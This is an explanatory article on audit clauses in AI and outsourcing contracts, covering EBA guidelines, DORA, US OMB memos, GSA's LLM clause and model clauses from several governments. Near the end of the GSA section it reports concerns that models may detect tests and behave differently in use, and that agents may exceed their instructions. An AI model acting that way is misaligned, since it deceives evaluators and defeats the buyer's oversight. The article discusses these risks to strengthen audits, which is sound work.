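# Right-to-audit clauses in AI contracts

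## Audit rights in outsourcing and the financial rules that require them

A right-to-audit clause is a contract term that lets a customer, or someone acting for it, inspect a supplier's systems, records or premises. Such clauses are standard in outsourcing, where a company hires an outside firm to do work it could do itself, such as processing payments or running a data centre. EU financial rules require them in banks' contracts with important technology suppliers, and governments and companies now include versions of them in contracts for artificial intelligence (AI).

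A bank that runs its own payment system can send its internal auditors to inspect it at any time. Once a supplier runs the system, the auditors lose that access, because a customer has no general legal power to search a supplier's premises. Short of a lawsuit, the bank sees only what the contract entitles it to see and whatever else the supplier chooses to show. Yet the bank still answers to its customers and its supervisor if payments fail or customers' data leaks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which sets detailed rules for financial firms' technology contracts, states that no such contract relieves a firm or its management of their regulatory obligations or their responsibilities to clients. An audit clause restores some of the access that the bank gave up by outsourcing.

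### Auditing the bill and auditing the system

Older audit clauses deal mainly with money. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, has long included an audit and records clause for negotiated contracts. Where the government reimburses a contractor's costs or pays by the hour, the clause lets the contracting officer examine the records behind those costs and visit the plants where the work takes place. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, may examine records of transactions under the contract and interview employees about them. Contractors must generally keep the records available for three years after final payment.

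These rights help the government establish whether it paid the right amount, and they cover how a system works only incidentally. The Comptroller General's right, for instance, does not require a contractor to create records it would not otherwise keep, so if a supplier never logged how its software reached decisions, auditors have no such log to examine. A federal auditor could use the clause to check the hours a supplier billed for adapting an AI model and still learn very little about whether the model works.

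The European financial rules start from the supplier's security, controls and continuity of service. Financial records are one item on a much longer list.

### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision, published its guidelines on outsourcing in February 2019. The guidelines are less binding than legislation. National supervisors must comply or explain why they do not, and banks must make every effort to follow them. Section 13.3, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Access, information and audit rights* (2019), covers audit in paragraphs 85 to 97.

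Several parties hold audit rights. Paragraph 85 requires every outsourcing contract to let the bank's internal audit function review the outsourced work, with more scrutiny where the risk is greater. Paragraph 86 covers the authorities that supervise banks and those that wind up failing ones. EU law already lets these authorities investigate suppliers inside the EU, so the contract only has to refer to those powers. If the supplier is outside the EU, as American suppliers are, the contract itself must secure the same rights.

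The heaviest duties attach to a critical or important function, meaning an activity whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, continuity or legal compliance. For these, paragraph 87 requires the supplier to grant two sets of rights to the bank, to its authorities and to anyone whom either of them appoints:

- **Full access.** This covers the relevant business premises, such as head offices and operations centres, and the devices, systems, networks, information and data that the supplier uses to provide the function. It extends to related financial information, to the supplier's staff and to its external auditors.
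- **Unrestricted rights of inspection and auditing.** These relate to the outsourcing arrangement, so the word "unrestricted" does not open up the supplier's whole business. A bank that rents payment software cannot use the clause to inspect an unrelated product.

Under paragraph 89, no other term of the contract may impede these rights. Other paragraphs keep audits manageable. The bank decides what to audit and how often, according to risk (paragraph 90). It gives reasonable notice of a visit, except in an emergency or where notice would defeat the purpose (95). It takes care not to endanger other customers who share the same systems (96), and for technically complex services it must check that its auditors have the necessary skills (97). Where relevant, the bank must also be able to carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on the supplier's defences (94).

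Under paragraph 88, a bank should take a risk-based approach to securing the same access and audit rights for functions that are not critical or important. It should consider the nature of the work, the operational and reputational risks, the length of the contract and the possibility that the function will become critical.

Suppliers dislike how broad these audit rights are, and the law firm Pinsent Masons expected them to resist. It noted that the EBA had declined requests to write standard clauses, so each bank had to negotiate its own wording. The firm thought a bank could comply and still give its supplier some reassurance about the scope of audits.

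The EBA (2025) opened a consultation in July 2025 on limiting its 2019 guidelines to services other than information and communication technology (ICT), because a separate EU law, described below, now governs ICT. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the EBA published the final text on 18 September 2026 as EBA/GL/2026/09, but as of 1 October it had not specified an effective date. The 2019 guidelines apply until the new ones take effect, and banks will then have two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into line. The new guidelines cover non-ICT supplier arrangements in general, not only outsourcing, and also address audit rights.

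The boundary between the two regimes is unclear. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, commenting on the new guidelines, objected that modern services mix ICT and non-ICT elements and that the EBA had left banks to classify them using unclear definitions. A call centre whose staff read out answers from a language model would be one such mixed service. Morrison Foerster also expects that firms will have to judge whether the ICT part of a mixed service is large enough for the ICT rules to apply.

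### What DORA requires in the contract

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. As a regulation, it directly binds banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms. Article 30, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), requires every ICT contract to oblige the supplier to cooperate fully with the authorities responsible for the firm. Only contracts that support critical or important functions must also give the firm itself a right to audit. DORA therefore requires less on this point than the 2019 guidelines, which extended audit rights to less important functions where the risk justified it (paragraph 88).

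Article 30(3)(e) frames the audit right as part of a right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously, and breaks it into four items.

**Access, inspection and copying.** The firm, a third party that it appoints and the competent authority all have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. Neither other contractual arrangements nor "implementation policies" may impede these rights. The mention of policies helps buyers because a supplier could otherwise sign a generous clause and then restrict audits through its own visitor policy or security rules. The right to take copies is narrower, covering only relevant documentation, on site, that is critical to the supplier's operations. Recital 73 mentions copying without the condition that the documentation be critical, but a recital cannot override the article, so a supplier could still resist copying by arguing that a document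 is not critical.

DORA requires the contract to include a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if other clients' rights are affected. For example, if the logs a bank wants to see also hold other banks' data, the supplier might offer a redacted copy or an independent auditor's report on that part of the system. DORA does not define what counts as an adequate alternative. The provision is probably best read as covering only the affected material, because the separate right of access remains unrestricted and any alternative needs the bank's agreement.

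The supplier must cooperate fully during on-site inspections and audits, whether the firm, its appointed auditor or an authority carries them out. Access is of little use if the supplier's staff won't explain the system.

The contract must include an obligation to provide details of the scope, procedures and frequency of audits. The provision does not specify which party must provide them, so a careful contract will. The provision also qualifies the word "unrestricted", because the parties may agree in advance how often audits happen and how they run, as long as the agreement does not undermine the right to audit.

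DORA makes one exception, for microenterprises, which are financial firms with fewer than ten staff and a very small turnover or balance sheet. A microenterprise may agree with its supplier to delegate its audit rights to an independent third party that the supplier appoints, and may ask that party for information and assurance at any time. Other financial firms keep their own audit rights even if the supplier appoints an auditor.

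### When a certificate or a joint audit will do

Few banks want to inspect every supplier in person, so pooled audits and certifications are common substitutes. In a pooled audit, several customers of the same supplier jointly organise one audit of it. A certification is a third party's report that a supplier meets a standard, and the supplier offers this report to customers in place of their own inspection. Paragraph 91 of the EBA's 2019 guidelines allows both, and the European Commission adopted the scheme with few changes in Article 8 of the delegated regulation.

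Article 8 requires the firm's internal policy on ICT suppliers to make contracts include rights to obtain information, inspect, audit and test. The policy must also require the firm to use its own internal audit or an auditor it appoints. The firm may add pooled audits, certifications and the supplier's ready-made audit reports "where appropriate". A Commission explanation in the files of the Council of the European Union likewise describes the firm's own audit as the rule and the others as permitted additions.

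A firm may not "over time rely solely" on certifications or on reports that the supplier provides. The regulation does not put a number of years on this. The firm may use them at all only if it meets eight conditions:

- It is satisfied with the supplier's audit plan.
- It makes sure that the report covers the systems and key controls that the firm itself has identified, and compliance with the relevant rules.
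- It assesses the content thoroughly and continuously, and checks that the report is not out of date.
- It makes sure that future editions will cover the key systems and controls.
- It is satisfied that the certifier or auditor is competent.
- It is satisfied that the auditor worked to widely recognised standards and tested whether the key controls operate effectively.
- It has a contractual right to request changes to the report's scope, at a reasonable frequency.
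- It has a contractual right to carry out individual and pooled audits at its discretion, in line with the agreed frequency.

The bank must meet most of these conditions itself, but the last two have to be in the contract. The final condition decides, or should decide, many negotiations. If a supplier offers a certificate to avoid granting an audit right, the bank may not lawfully accept it for a critical function, because a bank can use the certificate only if it already has that right.

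Pooled audits face fewer restrictions than certifications and supplier-provided reports, because the eight conditions and the bar on sole reliance apply only to the latter two. The customers or their appointee carry out a pooled audit and can ask their own questions. As the text stands, a bank could meet much of its duty through pooled audits alone where they are appropriate, though it remains responsible for the result.

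Article 6 of the regulation also requires a firm, before it signs a contract, to assess whether the supplier consents to terms that make audits "effectively possible", including on-site audits. The firm should therefore learn of any refusal while it can still choose another supplier.

### The objection from shared infrastructure

Cloud companies have argued that such rights make no sense for them. A large provider serves thousands of customers from the same buildings with the same standardised service. If each customer sent inspectors, the visits would be constant, most would cover the same controls, and every visitor would pose a small risk to other customers' data. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, providers made a version of this argument to the EBA before the 2019 guidelines, asking for a proportionate approach, particularly on access and audit. The EBA made no changes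 in response. It folded its earlier recommendations on cloud services into the general guidelines, and banks had to meet the same requirements whether or not the supplier was a cloud company.

According to the same account, the providers also pointed out that monopolists typically provide such services. That seems an odd reason for lighter inspection, because when most of an industry depends on a few suppliers, a failure at one does more damage and a customer unhappy with a certificate has fewer alternatives.

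The practical half of the objection is sound, and the rules address it by keeping the right but changing how customers exercise it. One pooled audit can replace dozens of visits. Certifications cover routine controls, and customers use alternative forms of assurance where data belongs to others. But the rules do not give customers bargaining power. A small bank has the same legal duty as a large one to obtain the clause, even from a supplier to which its business may matter little. To pool an audit, it also has to find other customers willing to organise one.

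### Direct oversight of critical providers

DORA also has public authorities inspect the largest suppliers themselves. The three European Supervisory Authorities (the EBA and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets) designate "critical" ICT providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they start from the registers of ICT contracts that financial firms must keep. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes four criteria for designation, which DORA's text lists as the systemic effect of a large failure at the provider, the importance of the firms that depend on it, their reliance on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

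The first list of critical ICT providers under DORA, dated 18 November 2025, has 19 names. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* highlights Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The others are Accenture, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, IBM, InterXion (part of Digital Realty), Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, so a buyer should check for a later edition.

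Each provider on the list has a Lead Overseer, one of the three authorities, which can demand documents, open investigations and inspect premises. If a provider refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer's recommendations after an inspection are not binding in the same way, but a provider that rejects one must explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

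The overseers have a small staff for the task. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts it at about 30 supervisors from 2026, for 19 companies, including some of the largest in the world. The article also stresses that designating a provider as critical does not change a financial firm's own responsibility. A bank that uses Microsoft's cloud for a critical function still needs its own audit clause.

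### Whether a hosted AI model falls under DORA

A bank that sends prompts to an AI model on a supplier's servers is almost certainly buying an ICT service under the text of DORA. Article 3(21) defines ICT services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems to one or more users on an ongoing basis. The definition does not mention AI, but a hosted model fits it because it is a digital service that runs on ICT systems and that the bank uses continuously. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* reads the term just as broadly and includes cloud computing, software and data analytics. A model that a bank downloads once and runs on its own machines is harder to classify, because the developer may provide nothing after the download.

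Whether the bank must have an audit right depends on what it uses the model for. A tool that drafts marketing copy is unlikely to support a critical or important function, but one that screens transactions for money laundering very likely does, since DORA's definition covers functions whose "defective" performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with its legal obligations. The word "defective" fits AI well because a model can run without interruption and still miss the transactions it is meant to catch.

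The bank's position also depends on whether it buys the model directly from the developer or through a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models through cloud businesses that are on the critical list, but the list includes no company whose main business is developing AI models. If a bank contracts directly with such a developer, no Lead Overseer supervises the developer, and the bank depends on the terms it can negotiate. If the bank buys another company's model through a cloud provider, the developer may be a subcontractor. The bank then needs a flow-down clause, which requires the cloud provider to put the same audit terms into its own contract with the developer.

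## What access US federal AI contracts demand

US federal agencies, like banks, often buy AI models through an intermediary, and their access to a model depends on the contract. The White House and the government's central purchasing agency rewrote the contract terms several times between September 2024 and October 2026. Throughout that period, agencies kept a right to test the models they buy, but the rules on what vendors must reveal about training grew weaker.

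### The 2024 memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) mixed duties, recommendations and options, so how binding each sentence was depended on whether it used "must", "should" or "may".

Most of the duties concerned AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as a system that decides who receives a benefit. For these systems, agencies had to obtain enough information from the vendor to monitor performance. They also had to consider whether the vendor must provide any or all of eight categories of information:

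- performance metrics, including real-world results for different demographic groups
- the source, selection and quality of the training data
- the methods and results of evaluations of the programme that uses the AI
- the testing and validation data, including any overlap with the training data
- how the system uses, transforms and retains input data, and whether the vendor can see it
- the version, capabilities and safeguards of the underlying model, as far as the vendor knows them
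- the intended purpose, known limitations and likely unintended consequences
- measures of data protection in transit and in storage

The duty to consider was weak because an agency could go through all eight categories and ask for nothing. It had to write a requirement into the contract only if it needed the information to comply with a law or policy.

The testing terms were firmer. Contracts had to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. OMB also required the agency to carry out independent evaluation, in which the agency or its agent tests the system, where practicable with data the vendor has not seen. Vendors had to allow enough access and time for tests in real-world conditions, including tests by outsiders working for the agency. Alternatively, the agency could accept the vendor's own results, in enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce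 them if practicable.

Under M-24-18, contract terms giving agencies access to the training process were mostly recommended or optional. Agencies *should* include terms that help them obtain the documentation and access they need to understand how a developer trained a model. Trained model artifacts, the files that training produces, *should* be available for the agency to review. Agencies *may* consider requesting training logs detailed enough to verify or repeat the training. The main exception was generative AI bought for general use across an agency, where the contract *must* require the vendor to document how the model was trained and evaluated, including its data, computing power and architecture.

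Few contracts for AI that didn't affect rights or safety came under these terms. The memo covered them only if the agency invited bids, or exercised an option to renew, at least 180 days after OMB issued it, which meant from about 23 March 2025. OMB rescinded the memo 11 days later, on 3 April. The deadline for AI that did affect rights or safety was earlier, on 1 December 2024.

### What its replacement kept and dropped

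The new administration's memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, kept much of the earlier memo's wording on tests, with some differences.

| Term | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that need testing terms | Those for AI affecting rights or safety | AI contracts generally, where applicable |
| Test data | Agency must use its own, hidden from the vendor where practicable | Agency must use its own, which should be hidden from the vendor |
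| Access for tests | Vendor must allow enough access and time, including for outsiders testing on the agency's behalf | Vendor must allow the access and time the agency needs; no mention of outsiders |
| Tests by the vendor instead | Agency may accept them, with results detailed enough to verify if practicable | Same, but the agency must also monitor the tests closely |
| Disclosure | Contract must not stop the agency disclosing how it tests or what it finds | Contract must not stop the agency *internally* disclosing how the vendor tests or the results |
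| Tests for discrimination | Vendor must supply results, where appropriate | No equivalent term |
| Information about training data | One of the eight categories to consider | No equivalent list |

The replacement is broader in one respect, because its testing terms are no longer limited to AI that affects rights or safety. It also requires agencies, to the greatest extent practicable, to test products before choosing a winner.

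Under the 2024 wording of the disclosure term, a vendor could not use the contract to stop an agency from publishing a poor test result. Under M-25-22 it apparently can, as long as officials remain free to share the result internally. OMB did not define "internally", so a contract should specify whether the word covers other agencies considering the same product. An agency that wants an outside laboratory to run its tests should also put that in the contract, since the memo neither forbids nor guarantees it.

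OMB now only encourages agencies to obtain documents that help them explain a system's outputs and track its performance. For high-impact uses, which roughly replace the rights and safety category, agencies should ask for enough description to complete an impact assessment. M-25-22 had its own 180-day delay, until about the end of September 2025, so neither memo covered most new purchases for nearly six months.

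In December 2025, OMB memo M-26-04 added guidance on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It implements a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles": truthfulness on factual questions and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a channel for reporting bad outputs. They can ask for more information about training and evaluation if needed. But OMB advised them against compelling vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training.

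### The first draft of a standard clause

These memos bind agencies, not vendors, so an agency has to write their requirements into a contract before it can enforce them against a vendor. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. On 6 March 2026, it proposed clause 552.239-7001 as a standard set of terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

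The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. On request, the contractor would have had to supply documents on the system's decision-making logic, its known biases and limitations, its performance, and the methods used to test it against the unbiased AI principles, along with any other information the government needed to monitor the system. But the draft described all of this as "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a vendor that had never recorded how it tested a model could probably have argued that it had nothing to hand over. Older federal records clauses leave the same gap.

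The testing right had fewer gaps. The government could run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the contractor had to provide the tools and interfaces for this. The government could test the system as configured for its users, so the contractor could not offer a specially prepared model for testing while officials used a different one.

GSA also protected its test questions by classing its benchmarks and methods as government data, which contractors may not use to train or improve a model. It accepted no duty to disclose them.

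These tests give black-box access, which means the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. The draft added a partial view of what happens in between by requiring systems that reason in steps, retrieve documents or act as agents to summarize their intermediate steps, give the reasons for choosing one model over another, and link to retrieved sources. It gave the government no right to enter a vendor's premises or interview its staff, so it fell well short of the "unrestricted" access that DORA requires for critical functions.

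A test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The contractor had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new models together for at least 30 days if the update was a major version and 15 days if it was minor. An agency could then run the same benchmark on both before it lost the old model. If a change made outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakened safeguards, the contractor had to report it within seven days. That period began only when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that did not look for such changes would seldom have to report one.

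If the system performed badly, the government could suspend its use until the contractor fixed the problem. If the agency terminated the contract for breach of the unbiased AI principles, the contractor had to pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system, which the draft did not cap.

### The June draft and the version in force

GSA's second draft, published on 17 June 2026, narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data. An agency buying a statistical model for detecting fraud, for example, would have to rely on M-25-22 and its own drafting. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including a trade-secret exemption from the duty to provide documents. Developers generally treat source code and weights as trade secrets, so the exemption would have let them withhold both from the government.

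The government kept its right to test with undisclosed benchmarks, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. The 30- and 15-day periods for trying out a new model and the "reasonable effort" standard were also unchanged from the March draft, although the law firm PilieroMazza called them far less burdensome than the earlier version.

The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which is an authorised departure from an agency's standing purchasing regulation that can be used before formal rulemaking. GSA (2026) instructs its purchasing staff to follow such deviations instead of the codified rule. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause before 19 October and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

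The GSA clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product with an LLM as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools among the products covered. The clause does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

The government can still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may now suspend use of the LLM "at any time", Will reported, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Suspension is probably the most useful remedy in the clause for a buyer, because an agency that sees a worrying test result can stop using the model that day without first proving a breach.

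The seven-day notice requirement also remains for material changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. The contractor must judge whether a change qualifies, and the repeated "material" gives it some room to decide that a change is too small to report.

If an agency terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning is now capped at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, which is an individual purchase under a larger contract. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million. If removing the system cost $1.5 million, the agency would pay the other $500,000. The June draft left the percentage blank and based it on the value of the contract. If the $4 million order were part of a $40 million contract, a 25% cap on that basis would have been $10 million.

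The period for testing a new model also appears to have survived. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the structure to private buyers, describes the clause as combining notice of model changes, access to the successor and buyer-run tests. It is less clear whether the trade-secret exemption survived, because Will's account of the changes does not mention it. GSA memo RGO-2026-01 contains the clause, so anyone who depends on the exemption or on a particular number of test days can check it there. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the June draft.

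The clause's wording may change again. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts agencies use to buy commercial products, in an update scheduled for 6 November 2026. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, with no date set.

### Contractors who do not hold the information

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for an association of federal contractors, made this its main argument against the documentation duties. A company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot see the training data, the internal logic or the developer's test methods, and does not have the documents it would need to produce. It cannot easily get them either,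 because the large developers sell on standard terms that they won't renegotiate for one customer.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted GSA to limit the duties to information the contractor possesses or controls, and to accept the developer's published security certifications instead of negotiated terms. It also suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. That seems the better idea for access, since GSA buys for the whole government and has far more leverage than any one reseller.

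GSA's June draft imposed flow-down obligations according to each company's role, such as developer or operator. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who built the model, and the final clause largely adopts that approach. Wiley explains that a subcontractor now means a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. Contractors can show compliance through flow-down, a subcontractor's written attestation and records of their own checks.

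The narrower flow-down leaves a gap in access. Suppose a contractor sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model. If the developer hosts the model and receives officials' prompts, it handles government data and the clause applies to it. If the contractor runs the model on its own servers, the developer never handles the data, and the clause doesn't help the contractor get documents from it. That protects the data well enough. But the agency has the same questions about how the developer trained the model in either case, and the clause binds the developer, which can answer them, only when it hosts the model.

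Despite GSA's concessions, contractors remain responsible for compliance, must use best efforts in vetting AI subcontractors, and cannot rely on commercial terms that conflict with the clause.

A related dispute concerned notice of model changes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a contractor may learn of a change only when the developer publishes release notes, if it does so at all. It asked GSA to limit the duty to changes the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. GSA kept the seven-day rule but confined it to material changes. Its concession on breaches of the clause was clearer. The June draft required a report within 72 hours of any known failure to comply, however trivial, while the final version requires a report only for a material violation.

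### Tests without a published standard

According to Alston & Bird's summary of GSA's July 2026 listening session, contractors also complained that the unbiased AI principles had no objective benchmarks or metrics, and that failing to comply could lead to suspension and heavy costs. Some proposed tying the principles to recognised standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

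An agency has good reason to hide its test questions, because a vendor that knows them can train a model to pass. It has much less reason to hide the standard the model must meet. The agency can tell a vendor how accurately its model must answer benefits questions without revealing which questions it will ask.

GSA removed most references to the principles, including the ban on embedding partisan judgments, and replaced the requirement that an LLM "must be truthful" with reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. It did not define a pass mark. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center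 for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought the final wording still left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did.

The power to suspend at any time makes that concern more serious, because an official does not have to cite a failed test. To make its evaluations credible, an agency could publish its criteria and thresholds in the order while keeping the questions secret. The reported terms do not prevent this.

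### The case for seeing more

Other speakers at the July session thought the draft gave the government too little access. One objection was that the summaries of a model's intermediate steps could leave out the step that went wrong and give officials a false sense of security. Speakers who raised it wanted the full reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Will's account of the final changes doesn't mention a right to those traces.

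Alston & Bird also reported a warning that models may detect a test and give the answers the evaluator expects, then behave differently in use. Keeping benchmarks secret offers only limited protection, because a model can detect the style of a test without having seen the questions. Testing the production system helps somewhat more, since officials use that same setting. GSA kept its right to test but announced no specific measure to address test detection. An agency can reduce the risk by drawing its questions from real work, in line with OMB's advice that test data should resemble the data the system handles in use.

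Speakers also asked GSA to extend incident reporting to harmful actions that a model starts on its own, and to the systems that train successor models. The June draft took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which was written for breaches of computer systems, so a contractor could argue that it did not have to report an agent that exceeded its instructions without compromising the security of any data or system. An agency that wants such behaviour reported should define it as an incident in its own order.

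## Drafting an audit clause for an AI system

Most buyers of AI have to write their own audit clause, because they have neither a regulator's list of mandatory terms, as banks do, nor a standard clause like GSA's. They should start with what they want to find out, because that determines how much access they need. A city that uses software to screen applications for benefits might want to know how often the software rejects people who qualify, why it does so, or whether the vendor knew about the problem before the sale.

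### Choosing what to inspect

The usual vocabulary for access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). At the time, audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on black-box access, which lets an auditor only submit inputs and see outputs. With it, the city could run old applications with known correct outcomes through the software, count the wrongful rejections and compare the rates for different groups. It could also change one detail, such as an applicant's address, and see whether the result changes. But these tests would not explain why the model makes a mistake, and they could miss failures on kinds of application that nobody tried.

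White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, the values it computes while processing an input, and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor can then mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it further). The city's auditor could look for signs that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, although methods for interpreting models are still imperfect. The weights would not show where the training data came from or whether the vendor ignored a bad test result.

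Answering those questions requires outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the vendor's internal test results. An auditor could use it to check whether the training data included people like the city's applicants, and to find out what the vendor knew at the time of sale. Documents alone can't establish that the current product works, because they may describe an earlier version.

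*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It also mentions a middle option, access to log-probabilities, which measure how likely each possible output is under the model. These can help show whether a rejection was a close call.

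*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put code and training methodology in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A contract that promises "white-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute over what the term covers, so the drafter should instead list the items the auditor may access.

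Few cities employ anyone who could analyse a model's weights, so the best combination for most buyers is probably black-box testing plus a short list of documents. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions* similarly require contractors to track and disclose the quality of training data, in addition to meeting the state's ordinary audit clause.

### Three sets of terms to borrow from

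Public bodies have published several model clauses that private buyers can also adapt. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) devote an article to audit. They are voluntary and do not represent the Commission's official position. Australia published model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency, which developed the Australian clauses, also offers a full contract for AI delivered over the cloud, the *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*.

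In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly local governments, offers a template addendum that agencies can attach to a purchase. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) lists auditing among the addendum's ten provisions, alongside subjects such as performance, bias and human oversight. The City of Everett, Washington, signed a contract covering similar subjects, the *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), under which it agreed to pay $460,000 over two years. The contract's audit term is only three sentences long.

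| Term | EU high-risk clauses | Australian cloud template | Everett's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | The buyer, its agent or an independent auditor | The buyer's representative, anyone it authorises in writing, the Auditor-General and the Information Officer | The city |
| Access | Information, risk management system, staff and premises | Premises, records and copies; a list of AI records is optional | Work processes, services, documents and staff |
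| Notice | Not specified | Reasonable prior notice | Not specified |
| Frequency | Once per calendar year or on a substantial modification | No limit | No limit |
| Cost | Buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee to the supplier, but no fee if the audit finds a breach | Each side pays its own; supplier pays the auditor's fees after material overcharging | No additional cost to the city |
| Confidentiality | Not specified | Auditor signs a deed if appropriate | Not specified |
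| Publication | Buyer may publish the conclusions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Remedy | Supplier must fix defects by the buyer's deadline or is in default | Supplier must promptly fix non-compliance and refund overcharges | Not specified |

The EU text has the strongest remedy, but it is worded too narrowly. The supplier must fix defects if it has breached "this article", meaning the audit article, although the auditor's report covers the whole agreement. A supplier could therefore argue that it must remedy a refusal to cooperate but not a biased model. The drafter should refer to the whole agreement instead.

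A buyer may struggle to trigger an extra audit if the clause requires a "substantial modification". The term means a change that the supplier's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A planned switch to a new model would not qualify, and the buyer may need the audit to find out whether an unplanned switch affects compliance. Simpler triggers are a new model version, a change to the rules around the model, a serious incident or a failed test.

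The EU's model clauses include a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. Procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells noted in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the 2023 edition of this version had no default audit term, and described the 2025 update as "really minor". Buyers who use the lighter version should therefore check whether it has an audit term and, if not, copy the article from the high-risk version.

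A right to audit after an update is more useful if the buyer can delay the update. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a contract checklist for justice agencies, recommends notice of any system change, revalidation after updates and a right to refuse updates that alter the risk. For a hosted model, the buyer can refuse an update only if the old version stays available, so the contract should require a period in which both versions run, as GSA's clause does.

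Suppliers worry about frequent, unannounced and unpaid audits. Pinsent Masons suggest agreeing a forecast schedule for the year, with the type and expected length of each audit, and leaving emergency audits outside it. They accept that a supplier may want payment for routine help, but consider a charge unreasonable when the audit follows a breach. The EU clauses make much the same distinction. Australia's template makes the supplier pay the auditor's fees only for overcharging, which suits an audit of invoices better than an audit of bias. Everett pays nothing extra for audits, though a vendor that expects many can include their cost in its price.

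The audit right should also outlast the service, because people may challenge a decision months after the software made it. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that when suppliers use AI to deliver a service, Australia's clauses require them to hand over records only while they are still using the AI. Everett's vendor must keep records for at least seven years after final payment.

### When the vendor pleads trade secrets

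If a city asks how a model scores applicants, the vendor may answer that the method is a trade secret. Vendors sometimes say the same about very basic facts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), one vendor of translation software told a public agency that its accuracy metric was proprietary, although the agency had to compare the software's accuracy with that of rival bidders' products.

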